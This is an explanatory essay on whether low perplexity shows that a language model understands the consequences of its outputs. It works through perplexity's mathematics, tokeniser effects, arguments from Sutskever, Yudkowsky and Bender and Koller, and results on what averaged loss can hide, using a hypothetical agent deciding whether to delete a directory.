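# Does low perplexity show that a language model understands the consequences of its outputs?

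## What does perplexity measure, and what would it mean to understand consequences?

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its perplexity is low when it assigned high probabilities to the words that came next. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which built such models for speech recognition from the mid-1970s, was the first to use the term for them, according to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*. Researchers still compute perplexity for the large neural networks behind today's chat assistants.

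Developers now connect those networks to other programs, so a line of output can be a command that orders supplies or deletes a file. People disagree about whether a model with low perplexity also understands what such a command would do. One side argues that text is full of actions and their results, and that no model can predict it well without some grasp of how actions lead to results. The other side replies that a system can learn to imitate people's words without acquiring that grasp, or can acquire it and never use it. Judging between them requires being clear about what perplexity measures and which of several abilities "understand" refers to.

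### From tokens to a score

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages may be split into more pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title by Einstein that has twelve words and 27 tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In one of the book's diagrams, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, and every other token less. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these same probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

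Scoring a model requires a text that somebody else wrote and that the model did not train on. At each position one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and ignores the rest. The negative logarithm of that probability is the log loss. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, 1/1024 costs ten, and certainty costs nothing. The average log loss over a text also goes by the name of cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

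$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{L}$$

(Natural logarithms, with $e$ in place of 2, lead to the same perplexity.)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. They add up to 6 bits, or an average of 1.5 bits per token, so the perplexity is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. The same result can be reached without logarithms, because the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is also about 2.83.

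A perplexity of 2.83 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. If the model instead gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 1.89.

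The same chapter compares three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million more. The first used only the overall frequency of each word and had a perplexity of 962. The second also used the previous word and reached 170, and the third used the previous two words and reached 109. Perplexity fell almost ninefold just because the models counted longer word sequences, and nobody would say that the third model understood business news. A large drop in perplexity can therefore come from very shallow regularities, at least when the starting point is poor. The chapter treats perplexity as a convenient stand-in for performance on tasks such as translation, since lower perplexity usually goes with better performance but does not guarantee it.

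### What counts as low

No model can reduce its average loss on ordinary text to zero, because the text is partly unpredictable. The chapter illustrates this limit with an example from information theory. Someone bets on one of eight horses in every race and has to send the choice to a bookmaker in as few bits as possible. The bets fall on the first horse half the time, on the second a quarter, on the third an eighth, on the fourth a sixteenth, and on each of the other four one time in 64. The entropy of this distribution, meaning the smallest average number of bits that any code or predictor can achieve, is 2 bits. A predictor that gives all eight horses equal probability has a loss of 3 bits on every bet. Learning the right probabilities would remove the extra bit, but no amount of learning can remove the other 2. The equal-probability predictor therefore has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect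 predictor has a perplexity of 4.

The split holds in general. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the model's, then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)}_{\text{expected log loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The second term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. Training can reduce this divergence but not the entropy.

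Nobody knows exactly how large the entropy of real text is. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about 1 bit per letter, compared with about 4.8 bits per symbol if 27 symbols were equally likely. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, note that probabilities from large language models later confirmed this figure. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives an estimate of about 0.71 bits per byte for its own collection of texts (an English letter usually takes up one byte). That estimate is the lowest loss that any of the compared models reached, so the true entropy could be lower. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that one cannot tell from a single model's loss on a word how much of it is entropy and how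 much is the model's own error, and that separating the two requires human judgements about the text.

Whether a perplexity is low or high therefore depends on the text. A perplexity of 10 is perfect on a list of random digits, with one token per digit, but on the digits of a multiplication table it would mean that the model had learned nothing. Perplexity also depends on how well the model fits the text. The model that favours red scores 1.89 on "red red red red blue", but about 6.6 on "blue blue blue blue red", which is worse than blind guessing. If the training data included the test text, the score comes out too good for a reason unrelated to prediction. Since the score is an average, a few badly mispredicted tokens barely change it.

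Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser. Suppose another tokeniser splits the four-token text above into two longer tokens, and a second model gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. The total loss is still 6 bits, but that is now 3 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 8, nearly three times the first model's. For this reason, the textbook allows comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies.

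Many researchers divide by the number of bytes instead, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokeniser. This fixes the fault in the example, but not every fault. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the resulting measure, bits per byte, were neutral, these models would tie, but on English web text the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Tokenisers are usually built from data by turning common strings into single tokens, so common text gets a higher probability before the model has been trained.

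Log loss also depends on the exact string, even when different strings have the same effect. A Unix administrator can delete a directory by typing `rm -rf` or `rm -r -f` before its name, and the result is identical. Yet a model that expects the first spelling has a higher loss when the test text contains the second. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the same problem affects every score that only the true distribution over exact texts can optimise. If several responses lead to the same outcome, such a score must also depend on how the model spreads its probability among them. Perplexity therefore partly measures how well a model predicts wording, regardless of what the words would do.

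### Imitation and reward

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model and is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the demonstrator is whoever wrote it, and the action is the next token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes pre-training in these terms. Pre-training minimises the same log loss that perplexity summarises. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the author's token more probable. Vassar's lecture slides,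 *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), explain that the procedure then discards the model's prediction and adds the author's token to the text before predicting the next one.

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When early researchers asked one to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers usually first address this in post-training by collecting instructions with good responses and training the model to predict the response tokens. This is still imitation, because only the data have changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, argues that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate, but nothing they can only judge. In its account, the model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good.

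Post-training with reinforcement learning instead scores what the model does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For assistants, the score often comes from a person or another model choosing the better of two responses. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, a program can reward correct answers. Neither kind of reward depends on whether a human author would have written the same words. However, the "outcome" being scored may be only a grader's opinion of a text, which is quite different from the text's later effects in the world.

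Deployed assistants are normally trained by both imitation and reward. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages for modern models (pre-training, instruction examples, preferences and checkable rewards), but note that the makers of closed models do not publish the details. Perplexity is closest to what pre-training optimises, so it is mainly evidence about the base model. If a finished assistant is careful about consequences, that may be the result of a later stage that was not designed to lower perplexity on human text.

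### World models, and a delete command

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen next, given a state and an action. Zhu warns that researchers use the term for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and contrasts it with a policy, which selects the action. With $h$ for the history so far, $g$ for the task, $a$ for an action and $o$ for what the system observes afterwards, the probability of the pair splits in two:

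$$p(a, o \mid h, g) = \underbrace{\pi(a \mid h, g)}_{\text{policy}} \times \underbrace{p(o \mid h, a, g)}_{\text{world model}}$$

In the record of a terminal session, an administrator's commands alternate with the machine's results. A language model that predicts the record token by token is trained on both with a single loss, and its perplexity on the record combines them. A lower perplexity therefore does not show whether the model has become better at predicting which commands administrators type, what those commands do, or both.

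A language model can also do the administrator's job. Jurafsky and Martin call a language model that can act by calling other programs an agent. Technically little changes, since the available actions are added to the tokens that the model can generate. Suppose that a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent has found a 40-gigabyte directory named `old_exports` and is about to issue `rm -rf /data/old_exports`, which deletes the directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Earlier in the session it listed the server's scheduled jobs. One of them, a nightly billing run, reads its input from that directory. Saying that the agent understands the consequences of its command could mean any of four things.

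*Describing consequences* means correctly saying, when asked, what would follow from an action. The agent would have to reply that the command permanently deletes the directory and does not move the files to a recycle bin. Manuals and help forums often state this, so a model could answer correctly by drawing on those passages alone. But what will happen on this particular server depends on facts that no manual contains.

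*Forecasting consequences* is predicting what will actually happen in a situation that training did not include. The agent would have to predict that tonight's billing run will fail and how much disk space the command will free. On Linux, if a running program still has a file open, deleting the file frees no space until the program closes it, so the command might free 5 gigabytes instead of 40. One can test a forecast by running the command on a copy of the server and comparing the results. But a system could pass that test for any command in any log, whoever had typed it, without representing the command as its own action.

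A model *recognises its own outputs as causes* if it represents the text it is producing as something that changes what happens next. The command `rm -rf /data/old_exports` does nothing when printed in a tutorial, but the machine runs it when an agent outputs it. The agent would have to represent that difference, and represent the disk's next state as depending on what it writes now. Pre-training consists of records of what other people did, and observing an action in a record is not the same as performing one. Even an agent that represents its command as a cause of the failed billing run may still issue it, if administrators usually delete the directory at that point.

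An agent *chooses by consequences* when it produces one output rather than another because of the outcome it expects. Such an agent would hold back the delete command, and perhaps ask the user first, because it expects the billing run to fail. One cautious act does not establish this, because an agent that imitates cautious administrators would ask too. A better test changes only the outcome. If the billing run is switched to a different directory, an agent that chooses by consequences should now delete the old one. Even this test is not conclusive, because a good imitator of sensible people would also switch, and it might do so either by working out the outcome or by matching a familiar pattern. The most informative cases are those where the command people usually give differs from the one with the better result.

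These abilities do not always build on one another either. Training with rewards could teach an agent to leave alone any directory that a scheduled job mentions. The agent would then avoid the damage in this case, but it might be unable to describe that damage when asked why it left the directory alone.

None of the four requires consciousness. Each concerns what a system predicts, represents or does, and researchers can study it without deciding whether language models are conscious.

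If a model's loss on a fixed text, with a fixed tokeniser, is close to the lowest that anyone has achieved, which of the four abilities is this evidence for, if any, and how strong is the evidence? The score is strong evidence for an ability if a model without it could hardly have scored so well, and weak evidence if such a model could have scored about the same. The answer may differ among the four abilities. Zhu gives a reason for caution about the last one in particular: a model may predict observations accurately and still miss the features of its environment most relevant to choosing an action.

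## Why might predicting text well require a model of consequences?

Much of what people write describes an action and its result. Recipes include warnings that a sauce will curdle if the eggs go in too early, court reports describe the injuries after a crash, and terminal logs record the machine's response to each command. The result depends on the action, so the words that describe the result depend on it too. A model that doesn't capture this dependence makes avoidable errors, and training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. According to this argument, if the loss falls far enough, the model must have captured which actions lead to which results.

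The cost of ignoring an action can be calculated. Suppose that in a large collection of logs, administrators either delete a directory or compress it, equally often, and then list what is on the disk. A model that ignores the command gives each of the two possible listings a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit. A model that knows what the commands do loses nothing. In general, let $c$ be the rest of the context, $a$ the action and $o$ the words that report the outcome. Even the best predictor that ignores $a$ has a higher expected loss than the best one that uses it, and the difference is

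$$I(o; a \mid c) = H(o \mid c) - H(o \mid c, a)$$

where $H$ is the entropy that remains once the predictor has used everything after the bar. This difference, the conditional mutual information, is zero only if the action makes no difference to the words that follow.

### The process behind the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the argument well known in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...". His main example comes from a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. The next word depends on who did what throughout the book. A reader who has ignored the clues can give each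 of five suspects a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 2.3 bits. A reader who has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits.

Novelists like surprises, so a model could also do better than 1/5 in this example by choosing the least suspicious character, without following any clues.

Sutskever had some evidence from OpenAI's early work. Before the company built its first GPT model, its researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons learned to track whether the review was favourable. In the same conversation, he pointed out that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. He argued that facts about the visible world leak into text slowly, but a model is trained on trillions of words, while a person hears about a billion in a lifetime. Both cases show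 that a network can learn about what text describes by predicting it, though neither involves an action and its result.

He was more cautious about the word "understand" in a talk that same spring, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). He said it is hard to define understanding clearly for a network but easy to measure and reduce its prediction error, so developers optimise that instead. If understanding just means good prediction, then low perplexity shows understanding by definition, and we learn nothing about consequences from it.

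Some AI safety researchers make the argument in terms of simulation, comparing a base model to the laws of physics and the characters and machines in its text to objects that obey those laws. Someone who knows the laws can work out what follows from a starting position nobody has observed. Likewise, a model that has inferred how situations in text develop could continue a scene with no precedent in its training data, which would be forecasting and not just recall. But a page of text contains very little information about the situation that produced it, and several different sets of "laws" may fit the training texts equally well yet lead to different predictions for a new case.

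### Predicting can be harder than writing

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can require far more knowledge than the people who wrote it had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and types "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8633. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. The product determines the primes, so their entropy given the product is practically zero, but no model will get near that loss.

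His examples from science and news bear more directly on consequences. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but the predictor has only the description of the method and must forecast what happened. A reporter likewise writes about the day's events afterwards, although perhaps nobody could have predicted them. In both cases the writer is recording something that has already happened, so imitating the writer's skill would not produce the right words.

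Yudkowsky then calls it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human. Readers objected in the comments that this compares a perfect score on one task with an ordinary human's performance. Chess and computing the digits of pi also allow performance above the human level, and the lowest possible loss tells us little about the loss that a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he needed only the narrower claim that training to lower the loss keeps rewarding better inference beyond the human level. That claim is right, but models don't necessarily learn the abilities that training rewards. For example, fast factoring would help a model predict the list of primes, but no model has learned it.

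### A queen sacrifice

In the examples so far, the outcome appeared in the text, but an outcome can also shape a text without appearing in it, as in chess. Suppose a game record begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6. Black's bishop on g4 attacks White's knight on f3, and White's queen is behind the knight. Moving the knight seems to lose the queen, but a strong player moves it anyway and takes the pawn on e5. If Black captures the queen, White's bishop takes on f7 with check, the black king has only one legal move, and White's other knight gives checkmate from d5.

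A predictor that accounts only for the next capture might give the knight's move a probability of 1/256, for a loss of 8 bits. One that calculates the line through to checkmate might give it 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Black may see the danger and leave the queen alone, in which case the checkmate never appears in the game record, but White's fifth move still depended on the possibility of checkmate. The argument therefore applies to any text in which people act on sensible expectations, such as contracts, battle plans, commit messages and apologies.

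However, this position is an old and famous trap. A model that had memorised it would score just as well as one that calculated the line, so only unfamiliar positions can be used to distinguish the two. Even in those, a network might judge the position from patterns on the board without working through the moves. Good prediction requires the model's output to vary with the consequences in the right way, but it doesn't show how the model achieves this. Experimenters have looked inside networks to find out. A base model also has little time to calculate because, as Yudkowsky notes, it computes each prediction in a fixed number of steps, even when the author spent hours on the passage.

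### What a near-optimal loss guarantees

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves that predicting text well helps with one modest kind of task, sorting texts into two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The paper treats sorting as next-word prediction. If "This movie is" is added to the end of a review, "good" should be a likelier next word when the review is favourable, and "boring" when it is not. A weighted sum of next-word probabilities can then classify the review, with positive weights for words of praise and negative weights for words of complaint.

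They call a task natural if such a sum works well with the true probabilities, meaning that its error is at most $\tau$ while no weight is larger than $B$. (The error is a penalty for answers that are wrong or not clear enough. With one common penalty, a classifier that always outputs zero has an error of 1.) Now take a model whose log loss, in natural logarithms, is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the task's texts in the text on which the loss is measured. Then a weighted sum of the model's own probabilities has an error of at most

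$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if a model's excess log loss is small, its probabilities are close to the true ones. The weighted sums of those probabilities are then close too, and so are the resulting errors. The share $\gamma$ appears because the entire excess might fall on the texts that matter for the task. If those texts make up a thousandth of the corpus, the model could have an excess of $1000\epsilon$ on them and none elsewhere.

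The guarantee is weak at realistic losses. Suppose film reviews are a thousandth of the corpus, and the words of praise and complaint together have a tenth of the probability, so the weights need to be about 10. To keep the second term below 0.1, the model's loss would have to be within 0.00000005 of the minimum, and nobody knows the minimum for real text that precisely. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly, and they prove a better bound that accounts for this. Their experiments with GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, support the basic idea. A classifier that used only the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words sorted sentences from film reviews with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for one that used the network's internal features.

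Deciding whether a command will destroy data is a sorting task too. The theorem applies to it if the true probabilities reveal the answer, which means that people who have just written the command tend to continue with words that show whether data was lost. If writers mostly don't mention the loss, or are wrong about it, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The theorem also requires somebody to choose the weights. It shows that the model's probabilities contain the answer, but not whether the model would use that answer when writing a command of its own.

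### The octopus

The best-known case against the argument is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

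The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how it works for B. The octopus cannot build one because it does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A accepts this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

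Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intent is about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much training data it gets. They argue that because people constantly have new things to talk about, a system that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies.

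Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 what someone being chased by a bear should do with only some sticks. One answer was to place the sticks over one's head, and another was to punch the bear and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They thought no pure language model, including GPT-2, could do this sum.

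That prediction has failed, because base models trained only on text now complete the sum correctly. Today's assistants also give sensible advice about bears and useful comments on devices the user has just invented. But the assistants have had post-training, and many have also trained on images, so their success alone would not refute a claim about pure text prediction.

The octopus also had less to learn from than a language model does. It overheard two people who had never mentioned fighting a bear, while a model's training text includes wildlife manuals and accounts by people who survived attacks. Bender and Koller deny that the quantity of text matters, but they accept that its content can. They imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code published on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They consider this impossible, since the code comes without its results. Colleagues pointed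 out that such code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably work out what programs do from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Text that pairs actions with outcomes therefore gives a model some information about consequences. The remaining disagreement is over whether a learner needs to be told which part is the outcome. A next-token predictor seems not to need this, because using the pairing lowers its loss.

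*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) offers a more formal reply, which starts from the premise that people speak for a purpose. A speaker who avoids redundancy will seldom say "a dog is barking" and then "an animal is barking", because the first sentence entails the second. Speakers' purposes therefore affect which sentences are likely to follow which, and one could use a perfect model of those probabilities to work out which sentences entail which. Models of the day may not have been good enough for this, according to the paper. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models and could detect entailment well above chance across many datasets, so the probabilities did carry information about meaning. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory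 predicted, because the theory had not properly allowed for the redundancy in human writing.

Part of Bender and Koller's case rests on their definition, so no experiment can overturn it. They say that if systems trained without any paired translations came to translate as well as those trained with them, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their octopus thought experiment doesn't fit well with a more practical case, an agent about to delete a directory. Commands, file names and error messages are all text, so both the action and its result can appear in the text a model processes.

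### Short of perfect prediction

Even perfect prediction covers only outcomes that leave a trace in the text. Suppose that, like the agent, an administrator deletes `old_exports`, the directory from which a nightly billing run reads its input. The administrator's log probably ends in the afternoon. The billing run fails at night and writes its error message to a different file on a different machine. If the two records never appear together in the training data, a model can predict both very well without connecting the deletion with the failure. As in chess, a careful administrator's hesitation would also be a trace of the danger, but only if the administrators in the data knew about the billing run.

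People also write down false beliefs about outcomes. If many forum posts claim that `rm` moves files to a recycle bin, a good predictor has to predict that claim in similar posts, even if it has learned from terminal logs that `rm` deletes the files.

A further problem is that, at a finite loss, a model can improve in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with consequences. Learning spelling, grammar, common phrases and facts about famous people all lowers the loss, while the few tokens that depend on an outcome barely affect the average. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text and found that people did worse than GPT-2-large, both in perplexity and in how often their first guess was right. GPT-2-large is also the model that recommended punching the bear, so a model can have better perplexity than people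 and still give useless advice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly notes that models may beat people at prediction because they store more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning.

The argument is strongest for a model's ability to describe consequences. A model that failed to predict what people regularly write about `rm -rf` in manuals and forums would have a higher loss than necessary. Low perplexity on the relevant kind of text is therefore good evidence that a model can describe outcomes that people describe often and correctly.

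A model's ability to forecast consequences is harder to infer. Once a model has seen millions of different logs, a compact rule for what commands do may predict them better than any feasible amount of memorising, which is the argument's main strength. But the test text usually resembles the training text, so a low loss on it does not show that the rule holds in new kinds of situations. Sutskever himself later said, in an interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

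Every step of the argument concerns actions described in text that someone else wrote, so it gives no support to the idea that a model recognises its own outputs as causes.

A model can predict the consequences of a move without choosing its own moves by them. In the chess position above, White has offered the queen. Game records often list the players' ratings. If Black is a beginner, the most likely next move is to take the queen, and a predictor that has worked out the checkmate should still give that move the highest probability. If a program has the model play Black by always choosing the move it rates most likely, the model will take the queen and lose two moves later. Sutskever similarly told Huang that pre-training teaches a model how a piece of text is likely to continue, but does not specify how anyone wants the model to behave.

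## What can a low perplexity hide?

Perplexity condenses a whole text into one number, but the outcome of an action may appear in a single token. Suppose that the record of a server session has 1,000 tokens, and one of them, "completed" or "failed", gives the result of the nightly billing run. Model A gives the right word a probability of 0.9, and its loss on each of the other 999 tokens is 2.00 (in natural logarithms). Model B gives the right word a probability of only 0.01, but its loss on each of the others is 1.99. The average losses are

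$$L_A = \frac{999 \times 2.00 - \ln 0.9}{1000} \approx 1.998, \qquad L_B = \frac{999 \times 1.99 - \ln 0.01}{1000} \approx 1.993$$

so model A has a perplexity of about 7.38 and model B about 7.33. Model B has the better score, yet if a program drew the decisive word from its probabilities, the word would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

Model A's loss on that word is 4.5 lower than model B's, but model B can make up for it with a loss that is 0.0045 lower on each of the other tokens. Slightly better predictions of date formats and file names would be enough. Even if model B gave the right word a probability of one in a million, its loss on each of the other tokens would only need to be 0.014 lower.

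Anyone who knows which token matters can check its loss separately and see the failure. In long documents, the tokens that matter are often those that depend on something much earlier. For the agent about to delete `old_exports`, the crucial line is the entry in the list of scheduled jobs, which may be thousands of tokens back. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that perplexity is an unreliable guide to how well models handle such documents because averaging over all tokens obscures the few that require the distant text.

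*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had perplexity on long texts comparable to that of models built to read far more. Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, so ignoring the rest of the text raises perplexity only slightly. On most of the tasks in the same experiments, such as answering questions about a long text, the models' results did not match their perplexities.

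Fang and colleagues propose a measure called LongPPL, which compares each token's probability given the full text with its probability given only the last part. It then scores the tokens for which the full text makes a large difference. On long-text benchmarks, they found a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and performance (−1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship), far stronger than for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL did not have this advantage on the short texts in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compared several styles of written reasoning using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Ordinary perplexity reached a rank correlation of 0.82 in that study, while LongPPL reached only 0.60 or 0.62, depending on its settings.

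### A wrong copy at almost no loss

For a common type of network, some failures of this kind are unavoidable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying, a task whose answers are easy to check. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, then must output the same string. At each step, the output is whichever bit the model rates more likely.

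The proof uses a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. The theorem covers transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, if they encode token positions in one of the usual ways. It applies to two inputs of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if the inputs differ at less than a fraction $\delta$ of their positions, the network's output probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$. Changing a single token therefore affects the output probabilities less and less as the input gets longer.

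Suppose the model can correctly copy the first $N$ bits of an infinite bit string for every $N$, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin. If $N$ is large enough, flipping one of these bits changes less than a fraction $\delta$ of the input, and the probabilities shift by less than the margin. The model then still outputs the original string, so its copy is wrong at the flipped bit.

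The loss at that bit is high but finite, given the proof's assumption that the software keeps every probability above a tiny minimum. Averaging divides this loss by $N$, so its contribution shrinks as the string grows, while the loss on the other bits stays about the same. If the model was almost certain of the original string, its average loss on the flipped string also ends up close to zero.

For example, suppose that a string has 1,000 bits and the model gives each original bit a probability of 0.999, both before and after the flip. The flipped bit then has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9, while the other 999 bits have a loss of about 0.001 each. The average loss is about 0.008, so the perplexity is about 1.008, which is close to the perfect score of 1 even though the copy is wrong.

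Further training on such strings would do little to correct the mistake, because the training signal is also an average. Veličković and colleagues show that the adjustment a flipped string produces approaches zero as the string gets longer.

They tested the prediction on a small transformer, which they had trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B. Each model was given two strings to copy, one all zeros and the other identical except for a 1 at the end. In both models, the probabilities for the two strings became more alike as the strings grew. The probability of copying the all-zero string correctly stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of ending the other copy with a 1 collapsed, even as the average losses on the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy because it miscounts the zeros and sometimes predicts a line break or the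 end of its answer too early.

The theorem guarantees that such strings exist, but not that they are common in real text, and it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will start to fail. Copying bits also involves no consequences. Still, many technical texts resemble these strings. For example, two long backup scripts can be identical except for one token that determines whether the system keeps old copies for 30 days or not at all.

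### Being right and being sure

Fang and colleagues put the blame on averaging. Veličković and colleagues argue that the log loss is also at fault, even on a single token, because it combines how often a model is right with how sure it is. They illustrate this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence. If $a$ is its accuracy and $c$ is the probability it gives to the answer it favours, its average loss is

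$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

| Accuracy | Confidence | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The model in the first row is right more often than the one in the second, but has a much higher loss. Each of its mistakes adds a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.6 for the second model. Its loss is also slightly higher than that of the last model, which has learned nothing and gives both answers a probability of 1/2. To match the second model's loss at 99% confidence, it would have to be right about 89% of the time.

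Perplexity can also understate the ability of an underconfident model. The model in the third row is the most accurate, but its perplexity is higher than the second model's because it gives its most likely answer a probability of only 0.60. Someone choosing among the first three models by perplexity would pick the least accurate.

Whether this is a defect depends on how people use the model. If a program always takes the favoured answer, only accuracy matters. But the probabilities also matter if an operator deletes a directory whenever the model is 99% sure that no job needs it. With the first model, 15% of those deletions would remove a directory that a job needs, and the operator would have no warning. Log loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so it rightly penalises this kind of overconfidence.

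To see how often a model with lower loss is less accurate, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to determine whether each contained an odd number of 1s. They saved a version every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, versions with lower loss were also more accurate, and the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The version that was most accurate on the long strings had one of the worst losses, because it gave its answers very high probability even when they were wrong.

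This task is known to be hard for transformers, so the reversal may be unusually strong. But testing whether a model can forecast consequences requires situations unlike those in its training data, and in those situations even the loss on the test itself may rank models wrongly.

### How closely loss tracks ability

Among ordinary models on familiar tasks, lower loss usually goes with higher ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks covering three areas, which were knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they collected roughly 100 million characters of recent text, using web pages for the first, GitHub code for the second and mathematics papers for the third. They measured loss in bits per character because the models had different tokenisers. In each area, the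 correlation between loss and average benchmark score was about −0.95. Over all three areas it was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score from its loss with a typical error of about three percentage points.

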